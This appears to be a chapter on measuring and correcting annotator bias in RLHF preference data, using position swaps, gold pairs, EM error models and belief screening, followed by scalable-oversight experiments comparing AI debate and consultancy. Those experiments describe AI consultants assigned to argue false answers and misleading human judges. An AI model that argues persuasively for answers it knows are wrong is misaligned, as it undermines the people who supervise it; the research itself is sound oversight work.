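A developer shouldn't admit an exposed annotator just because she says she can be fair. Signing a form or watching a training video first doesn't make her statement more reliable.

It makes more sense to ask the nurse what she has seen. Bakhshay and colleagues recommend that courts question jurors individually about the content of the publicity they have encountered. Similarly, the developer could ask the nurse, "What did the recruiter tell you about the two versions?" She can answer without judging her own impartiality, and the developer can then decide whether what she heard was likely to sway her. Asking her alone also keeps the other applicants from hearing her answer. The developer still depends on her memory and honesty, and both proved unreliable when psychologists asked participants about earlier studies.

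Robertson and colleagues suggest that courts might disqualify people who have seen prejudicial news. That advice is less convincing for preference data, partly because an annotator gives hundreds of labels, while a juror gives one verdict. In the malpractice experiment, the researchers could tell that the article had influenced the group, but not whether any particular person would have decided differently without it. A developer can look for bias in one annotator's answers, and so doesn't have to either accept her claim to be impartial or exclude her.

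News about crime is also unusually one-sided. Bakhshay and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 1,800 newspaper articles about 20 death-penalty cases in California. Three-quarters of the articles contained negative information, half were sensational, and only 19% included a positive statement about the suspect. Most exposure to chatbots is much less slanted. The nurse's six months of comparing answers for another company don't indicate which of two new answers should win. The jury findings are more relevant to the recruiter's remark about the new version and the senior doctor's choice, because both indicate which answer should win.

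A trial also has no gold items, because researchers usually can't say which verdict is correct. They instead treat the verdicts of unexposed people as the standard and count any departure as bias. Courts have their own reason to use this standard, since they exclude some information even when it is true. At Yount's second trial, the judge excluded his written confessions because the police hadn't properly told him of his right to a lawyer. A juror who convicted him because of newspaper reports of those confessions might have reached the correct verdict unfairly.

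No such rule applies to paracetamol. If the nurse's labels differ from those of unexposed nurses, the developer can check a dosing guide to see which labels are correct.

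## Measuring an annotator's bias from their answers

An annotator's promise to be fair is weak evidence, but a developer can arrange the response pairs so that a bias shows up in the annotator's hundreds of judgments. Tests range from showing a pair again with the responses swapped to writing pairs for which the developer already has a trusted judgment.

### Swapping, repeating and rewording pairs

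Swapping the positions of the two answers tests whether an annotator favours one side of the screen. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs, then judges them again a week later with left and right reversed. She picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs, and the same side both times in the other 20. If that side was the left in 18 of the 20, she almost certainly favours the left, because someone with no preference would produce such an uneven split only about once in 2,500 tries. If it was the left in ten and the right in ten, she is inconsistent but shows no preference for either side.

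Many projects randomise the positions of answers without testing annotators for position bias. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness, and randomised which side each answer appeared on. This stops a preference for the left side from favouring one kind of answer, but doesn't show which annotators have that preference. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs, which is too few to tell.

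A swap can't detect a preference for long answers, since a long answer is just as long on the other side of the screen.

Showing an annotator the same pair twice, with the answers in the same order, measures how much their choices vary by chance. An annotator who independently picks the better answer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who always picks the longer answer will do so every time. Repetition can therefore expose carelessness, but a developer who used it alone would rank the most rigidly biased annotator first. It also can't detect ignorance, because a nurse who believes in an outdated dose will make the same mistake next week. If she remembers the pair, she may also repeat her earlier choice to be consistent, so the developer should leave time between repeats and avoid memorable items.

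Rewording tests for bias by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same. The developer might take two answers about paracetamol, one warm and one curt, and write a second version of the pair with the tones swapped. If the nurse's choice follows the tone rather than the dose, tone is determining the choice. The disease-outbreak problem uses the same method. The two versions may not be equivalent, though, because a warmer answer often adds a reason or drops a warning, and a nurse who responds to that isn't biased. Rewording also can't detect a bias towards a feature that both versions share.

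None of these three tests needs a trusted answer, so they can show that something irrelevant changed the annotator's choice, but not whether her usual choice is right.

### Gold pairs with a misleading feature

A gold pair can test for accuracy and bias together if an irrelevant feature favours the worse answer. Take 100 gold pairs in which one answer is longer. The longer answer is better in 50 of them and worse in the other 50. Two annotators take the test:

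| | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the longer answer is worse | Total right | Times the longer answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Annotator B | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80 | 70 |

Annotator B chose the longer answer 70 times, though it was better only 50 times. A developer who looked only at the total would treat the two annotators as equals.

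The difference matters more when the developer pools labels. The majority vote of five independent annotators like A is right about 94% of the time. With five like B, the majority is always right when the longer answer is better but only 68% of the time when the longer answer is worse, for an average of about 84%. Voting corrects fewer of B's mistakes because they are concentrated on pairs where the longer answer is worse, while A's are spread evenly.

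A hundred pairs is enough to tell A and B apart, but 20 would be barely enough. With ten pairs of each kind, a developer who flagged anyone who chose the longer answer at least 13 times would wrongly flag about 8% of annotators like A and miss about 17% of those like B.

An annotator could pass this test and still favour confident answers or answers from a familiar chatbot. To check for these biases too, the developer can vary several features at once, as long as they don't always occur together. If the longer answer is also the more polite one in every pair, the developer can't tell which feature the annotator preferred.

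The position of the mistake matters too. De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text and had participants move the mouse over it to read, so that they could record what participants looked at. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. If the wrong dose is always in the last sentence of a long gold answer, an annotator could fail the test because she likes long answers or because she stopped reading. Putting some mistakes near the beginning would help to distinguish the two, as would recording what annotators read.

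Such records aren't a substitute for gold pairs, however. Participants re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they went on to choose, and re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators. Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because people take longer over difficult pairs. Both findings concern agreement, so they don't show which annotators were right.

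### Adding a bias term to the preference formula

The standard preference formula can be extended to give each annotator two numbers of her own:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b(r_i − r_j) + g(x_i − x_j))))

As before, r is the quality score of an answer. The new variable x measures an irrelevant feature, for example 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. The annotator's discernment, b, is how strongly she responds to quality, and it corresponds to β in Daniels-Koch and Freedman. How strongly she responds to the irrelevant feature is g. An annotator with a g of 0 ignores length, and one with a negative g prefers shorter answers.

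Suppose the better answer in every gold pair scores 1 point higher than the worse one. The annotator's log-odds of choosing correctly (the logarithm of correct choices divided by incorrect ones) are then b + g when the longer answer is better and b − g when it is worse. So b is the average of the two log-odds, and g is half the difference between them.

B made no mistakes on the first 50 pairs, which would make the log-odds infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of right and wrong answers in each set. B's log-odds are then ln(50.5/0.5) = 4.62 and ln(30.5/20.5) = 0.40, so b is about 2.5 and g is about 2.1. For A, both log-odds are ln(40.5/10.5) = 1.35, so b is 1.35 and g is 0.

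B is the more discerning judge. The formula predicts that, on pairs of equal length, B would be right about 92% of the time and A about 79%. B's figure depends partly on the remedy (adding a whole answer instead of a half lowers it to 90%), but B ranks above A regardless. A developer who rejected B for bias would lose someone who may be very good at judging answers of similar length.

The same numbers also show why B's labels should still be used with caution. On the gold pairs, where the gap in quality is 1, B chooses a longer but worse answer about 40% of the time. If the gap were only 0.2, the formula predicts that B would do so 83% of the time, because the smaller difference in quality would do less to offset B's preference for length. Developers tend to write gold pairs with clear answers, since they can easily be sure which answer is better, so a test can understate how much a bias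 will affect the close pairs in a real project.

### Estimating error rates without gold items

Gold pairs are expensive, and statisticians have long tried to judge observers without them. In medicine, several doctors may record different answers for the same patient, and there may be no way to find out which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases. The guide to the statistical software Stan compares an annotator to a diagnostic test that sometimes gives a false result, and the truth about each item to the unknown disease.

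Applied to pairs with a longer and a shorter answer, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each pair a provisional probability that the longer answer is better. The share of votes will do, so if four of five annotators chose the longer answer, the probability is 0.8.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate two rates for each annotator: how often she chooses the longer answer when it is better, and how often she chooses it when it is worse. Also calculate how often the longer answer is better overall.
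3. Use the rates to work out a new probability for each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The third step is the most important. Suppose the algorithm has correctly estimated that A chooses the longer answer in 80% of pairs where it is better and 20% of pairs where it is worse, and that B does so in 100% and 40%. On one pair, A chooses the shorter answer and B the longer. If the longer answer is better, the chance of these choices is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20. If the shorter answer is better, it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. When both answers are equally likely beforehand to be better, the probability that the shorter one is better is 0.32/0.52, or 62%. A simple vote would be tied, but the algorithm gives B's choice less weight because B often picks the longer answer even when it is worse.

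A model of this kind measures more than agreement. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) applied one to crowdsourced labels of word meanings and concluded that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data.

### Separating correctable bias from random error

A developer who knows an annotator's error rates can correct some of her mistakes. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, argue that earlier methods misjudged workers because they did not separate recoverable bias from unrecoverable error. If an annotator picks the worse answer in every pair, her accuracy is 0%, but the developer can reverse her labels to get perfect ones. Nothing can be recovered from the labels of an annotator who flips a coin, even though she is right half the time.

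They solve this by replacing each label with what it implies about the right answer. A is right 80% of the time, whether A chooses the longer or the shorter answer. But B was right in 50 of the 70 cases (71%) where B chose the longer answer, and in all 30 cases where B chose the shorter one.

They then score how uncertain these implied answers are. If p is the probability that one answer is better and all mistakes are equally bad, the uncertainty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 0 for certainty. A's labels leave an uncertainty of 0.32. B's labels leave 0.41 when B picks the longer answer and 0 when B picks the shorter one, which averages 0.29 when weighted by how often B picks each. On a scale where coin-flipping scores 0 and certainty scores 1, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.43.

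The majority vote of five annotators like B was right 84% of the time. A developer who knew that they never wrongly choose the shorter answer could instead accept it whenever at least one of them chose it, and would be right more than 99% of the time. But this rule is fragile, because a perfect score on 50 pairs doesn't prove that B never makes this mistake. If annotators like B wrongly chose the shorter answer in 2% of the pairs where the longer one was better, the best rule would be to accept the shorter answer only when at least two of them chose it. That rule would be right about 95% of the time, roughly the same as five annotators like A.

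Raykar and Yu (2012) describe the usual crowdsourcing pool as a mixture of experts, novices, spammers, and biased or malicious annotators. A single accuracy score can't separate these groups. Separating them is most useful for biased annotators, whose labels a developer might otherwise throw away.

### When most annotators share the bias

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, given the right answer. In the example, the five annotators like B meet this condition, so the algorithm could in principle detect their bias towards longer answers from the labels alone. All five would choose the longer answer when it was better, and they would usually split when it was worse.

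The nurses who learned an outdated dose don't meet the condition. Suppose ten nurses judge 100 pairs. All ten are right on 70 pairs, but on the other 30, seven choose the wrong answer because they learned the old dose. Those seven make 210 mistakes in total, and the other three make none. The labels would look the same if the seven were always right and the three were wrong on those 30 pairs, which would be only 90 mistakes. An algorithm that treats mistakes as independent will find this second explanation far more likely because it involves fewer mistakes. It will rate the seven nurses at 100% and the three up-to-date ones at 70%. Recruiting more nurses in the same proportions would only make the algorithm more confident in these wrong ratings.

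The preference formula has the same problem. If all the annotators have the same b and g, the expression b(r_i − r_j) + g(x_i − x_j) equals b(s_i − s_j), where s_i = r_i + (g/b)x_i. The labels are therefore exactly what unbiased annotators would produce if length made an answer better. For a group of annotators like B, g/b is about 0.84, so a reward model would learn that being the longer answer is worth 0.84 points of quality. Differences between annotators can show that B likes length more than A does, but not whether A is neutral, B is neutral or both are biased. Telling these cases apart requires pairs whose quality is known from another source.

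The MTurk experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this in practice. Filtering workers with MACE, another model of this kind, raised their agreement with one another but gave little sign that they matched the experts. However, the estimate of their agreement with experts was too uncertain to show that a shared bias was the cause.

### Beliefs and identity

Gold pairs work only if someone can verify the correct answers, which is much harder when judging whether a remark is insulting than when checking a drug dose. Researchers have therefore tried to predict labels from who the annotators are and what they believe.

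The most informative study is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which Röttger and colleagues used to show the cost of measuring opinion. In it, 641 annotators in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found each of 15 posts. Five expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The annotators also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

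| Correlation with | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English posts, rated racist | Posts with swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
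| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

A correlation of −0.57 is large for this kind of research, and means that the questionnaire on racist beliefs accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. But part of the correlation may arise because the questionnaire and the posts cover some of the same opinions. The questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the posts reads "Where is white history month?" People who agree with that post are likely to agree with some of the questionnaire too.

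The correlations for African American English are tiny. A value of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Annotators' race predicted their ratings much less than their beliefs did. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Only 13% of the annotators were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, a developer who chose annotators by race to get a particular view of such posts would have gained little here.

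Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 annotators and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Annotators with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, so the reason for the ratings is harder to identify.

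Age and personality may also matter. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) related 170 annotators' labels to these traits, but it used only one hateful post and one neutral post, so its findings may not hold for other posts.

Applying these findings to preference data takes some care, because these annotators rated single posts. An annotator who finds all swearing offensive will mark down both answers if both contain it, so her choice between them may be the same as anyone else's. Her values affect the label when only one answer contains swearing.

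### Bias or a difference of view

Sap and colleagues use the word "bias" for both simple variation between annotators and harmful errors. If bias means favouring a feature that should not count, a correlation between annotators' beliefs and their answers can't establish it, because the correlation only shows that people at one end of a belief scale answer differently from people at the other. Establishing bias also requires deciding what the right answer is, and for whom.

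One of the harmless posts in African American English makes fun of people who feel proud of buying shoes that everybody else will have. An annotator who calls it racist because of the dialect has probably misread it, and few developers would want that label for any purpose. Sap and colleagues suggest including annotators who speak the dialect, or explaining to the others that it isn't toxic in itself. A developer could give the explanation to a random half of the annotators. If their ratings were lower than the other half's, lack of knowledge was probably part of the problem, though some people might just be trying to please.

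An annotator with traditional values may be offended by a swear word in a complaint about mosquito bites without having misunderstood anything. Her label is an error if she was supposed to apply a company policy that allows mild swearing. But if the company wants to know how its users would react, her label is good evidence about users like her, and changing it would make the data worse.

The anti-Black posts are the hardest case. A low rating can be clearly wrong under a written policy that defines racist content, whether or not the annotator holds racist beliefs. But a survey of what the public finds offensive has to count the same rating, even if it reflects those beliefs. A developer can choose not to let public opinion decide what is offensive, but it should then say that it is applying its own standard.

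If a developer has a standard, gold items written to that standard are a better screen than a questionnaire about beliefs. Scores on the questionnaire about racist beliefs left two-thirds of the variation in the racism ratings unexplained, so a cutoff on those scores would exclude some people who would have applied the standard correctly and admit others who wouldn't. Annotators' beliefs are more useful for describing a finished dataset. Sap and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside the labels, so that anyone who trains on the data knows whose views it contains.

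### Temporary states

So far, b and g have been fixed for each annotator, but a nurse may judge differently at the end of a distressing shift than in the morning. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that such changes could distort preference data on a large scale. They think annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, whether or not those answers are better.

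If a share f of the labels comes from annotators in a state that raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the probability across all labels rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model fitted to that split would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other.

The last step of RLHF can enlarge this gap. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. If λ is 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

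Adding more annotators wouldn't remove the shift, and if people who work under the same conditions shift together, it would also be hard to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Checking the reward model against more labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift either.

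All of these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the idea a hypothesis and report no test of it. The evidence that data workers suffer strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Chew and colleagues found that error varied less between rounds of labelling than between annotators or items, which is weak evidence that temporary states have only a minor influence. But their annotators were judging sentence logic, which was unlikely to upset them.

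Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study to check whether their measures of emotional style work. It would compare the style of three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts. They accept that a positive result couldn't show that annotators' states caused any differences in style. It would be particularly weak evidence of this because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons.

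A developer with its own annotators could test the idea directly by giving a randomly chosen half of them distressing prompts in the morning and ordinary ones in the afternoon, and the other half the reverse. At midday everyone would judge the same gold pairs, including some in which the more comforting answer gives the wrong dose. If the annotators who started with distressing prompts chose the comforting answer in 40% of those pairs, and the others in 25%, the morning's work would be the likely cause. A new set of gold pairs after a few days' rest would show whether the effect wears off.

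## Experiments with uninformed, informed and opinionated judges

Annotators can settle a disagreement about paracetamol with a dosing guide, but they can't check the answers to some questions that people ask AI systems. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers in this field often recruit people who don't know the answer, which resembles a rule against prior exposure but has a different purpose.

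### Why researchers want judges who don't know the answer

Suppose researchers want to find out whether an AI's explanation helps people choose the correct dose. Nurses who already know the dose will nearly all choose correctly with or without the explanation, so the researchers would learn little from their choices. If they instead recruit teachers who don't know the dose, and those who read the explanation do better than those who don't, the explanation probably helped. The researchers still need the correct answers to score the judgements, so they pick questions that experts have already settled and hide the answers from the judges.

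Most of these experiments compare two ways of helping a judge, debate and consultancy. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the truth will usually win. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues the other side.

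In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) present consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. Like the judge in consultancy, an RLHF annotator has to evaluate the output of a system that may be wrong, usually without an opponent to point out its mistakes. But consultancy exaggerates the danger, because chatbots don't normally argue for the wrong answer half the time.

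### Keeping judges away from the story

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Because the events were invented, general knowledge helped little. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, and the debaters could quote only short passages. The researchers also hid how long each debater took to write, because the one defending the wrong answer often took longer.

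Most of the debaters came from a university debating team and stood in for future AI systems. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after consultancy with one. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

These judges were unfamiliar with the stories but had plenty of exposure to this kind of task, because the same 19 people took turns as judges and debaters. Consultancy started four months after the debates, which gave the judges more time to practise and, if anything, should have favoured consultancy.

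A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used stories from the same collection and again did not let the judges read them. Human judges answered correctly 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In earlier work, annotators who could read the stories scored 89% on similarly hard questions, although they would probably have done better on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected. The models in both experiments are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

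Khan and colleagues also screened their judges, keeping 21 of the 30 people they hired based on agreement between annotators and the quality of their written explanations. They ignored whether the judges' answers were correct because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the answers. The 88% therefore applies to screened judges, and an unscreened group might have done worse.

Admitting some judges who had read the stories would have made the benefit of debate look smaller. If 30% of the judges had read them and always answered correctly, accuracy would have been 72% without help and about 92% with debate, a gain of 20 points instead of 28. But a developer who only wants correct labels would be better off including these judges, because accuracy with debate would rise from 88% to about 92%.

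### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges for their existing views on COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people through Prolific and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, also aiming for demographic balance. After they removed people who had given rushed or thin answers, 68 judges remained. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical, meaning they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

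The judges assessed 121 specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific articles, which the judges couldn't see. A judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o and answered again.

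| | Right before | Right after | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 232 |
| Skeptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 216 |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | 227 |
| Skeptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 221 |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the skeptical judges more accurate. The difference comes mostly from sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, as regrouping the published results shows:

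| Final accuracy in consultancy | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 86% | 29% |
| Skeptical judges | 82% | 47% |

Mainstream judges followed the consultant more often, whether it was right or wrong. People who distrust official advice about vaccines may also distrust an AI adviser, though Rahman and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Each group had only 34 people, so a few very trusting judges could account for much of the gap.

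Which group of judges is more accurate depends partly on how reliable the consultant is. If each group kept following the consultant at its current rate but the consultant was right 90% of the time, the more trusting mainstream judges would be right about 80% of the time and the skeptical judges about 78%. The mainstream group would be more accurate once the consultant was right more than about 81% of the time.

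Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

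The researchers didn't assign judges to debate and consultancy at random, which weakens the comparison between them. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them, based on thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, to judge debates. By then those judges had done six or seven practice sessions on average. Accuracy before the discussion was only about two points higher in the debate sessions, so the chosen judges didn't seem to know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which is what the task required.

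The advantage of debate is also much less certain for skeptical judges. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, but 2.7 points of that gap existed before the discussions began. Even the full gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The evidence that debate helped mainstream judges more than skeptical ones is suggestive at best (p = 0.13).

### What this means for choosing judges by belief

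Admitting only judges with mainstream views would have gained very little here. Before receiving any help, these judges were more accurate by 2.2 points in the debate sessions and 4.1 points in the consultancy sessions. After consultancy, admitting only them would have lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%. Someone can accept the scientific consensus on vaccines and still know nothing about how well cloth masks filter particles.

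Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the judges were unbiased, though. Suppose the truth favors mainstream views in half of the claims and skeptical views in the other half. Mainstream judges might be right on 80% of the claims that favor their views and 48% of the rest, for an average of 64%. Skeptical judges might be right on 78% of the claims that favor their views and 46% of the rest, for an average of 62%. Both groups would be heavily biased in opposite directions, but their overall accuracy would be almost the same. This is one argument for politically balanced panels, and for including truths unwelcome to each side among the gold items on a controversial subject.

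The experiment can't show whether strong opinions make people worse judges, because it had no neutral group. Opinions on both sides would look harmful if people without firm views had scored 75% before any help, but would look like a sign of knowing something about the subject if those people had scored 50%. Researchers could add a neutral group by also recruiting people who gave mixed or unsure answers in the first survey. The selected judges were also unusually clear and consistent, so they may not be typical of people who share their views.

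### Judges who started with a mistaken belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people each judged one case in one of five conditions. The cases covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about.

Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, one said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it only funded research and gave up. People who think that no such aircraft ever existed are likely to choose the second statement, which is false. Participants chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning one copy as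 a consultant.

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general belief, debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken general belief, debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Correct general belief, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Mistaken general belief, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so its gain could be partly due to chance. If many people were guessing, a group that had guessed badly the first time would tend to score closer to 50% the second time.

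The individual changes of mind count against that explanation. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. People who were guessing again would have switched at about the same rate in both directions. That is roughly what happened after consultancy, where 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one. Debate therefore probably helped, although the groups were small.

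General beliefs predicted accuracy much better here than in the COVID-19 experiment, because Carro and colleagues wrote the specific statements to follow from the general ones. Their general question also has a checkable answer, so it works much like a gold item on the same subject. People who answered it correctly got 62% of the specific questions right before the debate, while people who answered it incorrectly got only 44% right even after the debate. Debate didn't make up for poor knowledge of the subject, and accuracy was highest after the debate among people with the right general belief.

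A developer could use this kind of screen for the medical chatbot. The developer would probably learn more about an applicant's labels by asking her whether paracetamol and ibuprofen are the same drug than by asking whether she trusts doctors.

Carro and colleagues didn't have a neutral group either. Everyone had to choose one of the two general statements, so people with no idea had to guess, and some landed in each group by chance. Including them would tend to make the two groups look more alike than groups made up only of people with real convictions.

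Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy after consultancy, rising from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. It was more useful after debate. In a larger pool that included people who later took part in group discussions, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would have discarded nearly three-quarters of the data.

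Judges' own reports of their knowledge may be even less useful. Among the 369 participants in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), neither self-reported expertise nor familiarity with a bias measurably protected against it.

Talking to other judges didn't help either. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate answers worked somewhat better. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, so voting became useful only once the debate had corrected enough people.

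### AI judges that already knew the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models weaker than the debaters. Developers already get some preference judgements from AI models, so it matters whether debate could improve those too.

Many of these models had probably been trained on the relevant facts. Before reading a debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time, and the debate raised this to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

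Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This would explain why the stronger models gained little, since they had less to learn. It doesn't explain Gemma's fall, which looks more like a weak judge being talked out of correct answers. Similarly, when mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up about 60% of the time. Judges apparently need to be able to defend the right answer against a fluent argument, as well as know it.

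In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. But the instructions told the model to answer from an assigned point of view, and also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. It may have kept its wrong answers just because it was following the first instruction, so this result is weak evidence about people with sincere beliefs.

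### Informing annotators after selecting them

These experiments also suggest an alternative to recruiting people who already know the answer. The judges hired by Khan and colleagues improved from 60% to 88% accuracy without reading the stories. A developer could choose careful people who know nothing about paracetamol and give them the information they need.

The oversight researchers held back the stories to imitate a future in which people can't check the facts for themselves. A company with a current dosing guide has no reason to withhold it and can give it to every annotator, including the nurses who learned the old dose. The same goes for company policies, statutes and anything else that someone can look up.

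A reference work is also cheaper to use than a debate. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes each, so at $15 an hour each judgement would cost $2.75. An annotator might need ten minutes to read a dosing guide, but could then use it for hundreds of pairs. Debate makes more sense for difficult questions that no reference work settles.

The worst way to inform annotators is probably to show them one AI's verdict, which puts them in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A developer that has to use an AI adviser should at least find out how often the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 experiment, an adviser would have had to be right about 60% of the time to avoid making the mainstream judges less accurate.

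If every annotator reads the same debate, a misleading argument in it could lead them to make the same mistake, which voting can't correct. Generating a separate debate for each annotator would reduce this risk.

A parent who has read the dosing guide can no longer give an uninformed first impression of the answers. If the developer needs both that impression and a judgement of safety, it can ask parents to choose before reading the guide and again afterwards, as the debate researchers did. Some people will stick to their first choice to seem consistent, so the developer could also show a few annotators the guide from the start and compare their choices with the others' second choices.

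## Excluding, weighting or balancing annotators, and testing the effect

When a test shows that an annotator favours long answers, the developer can stop using her labels, give them less weight, correct them, or add an annotator who favours short answers. Suppose ten annotators compare pairs of equally good answers. Eight choose the longer answer half the time, and the other two choose it 80% of the time.

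| Response | Longer answer's share of choices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 56% | None |
| Exclude the two | 50% | A fifth of the labels |
| Count their labels at half weight | 53% | In effect, a tenth of the labels |
| Correct their labels for length | 50%, if the correction is accurate | Enough test pairs to estimate each bias |
| Add two people who choose the longer answer 20% of the time | 50% | Two more annotators |

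### Exclusion, weights and corrections

Halving a biased annotator's weight leaves about half of the bias in place. Weighting works better against random mistakes. For example, if one nurse judges doses correctly 90% of the time and four others do so 70% of the time, all independently, a simple majority vote is right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the best nurse alone. Weighting each vote by the natural logarithm of the nurse's odds of being right gives the best nurse's vote a weight of 2.20 and each other vote 0.85. The other four can then overrule her only when they all agree, and the panel is right 92% of the time.

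Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly suggest multiplying the penalty for each label by a score for the annotator's reliability when training a reward model. The score measures only how consistently a person answers, so a developer who uses it also needs a test for bias.

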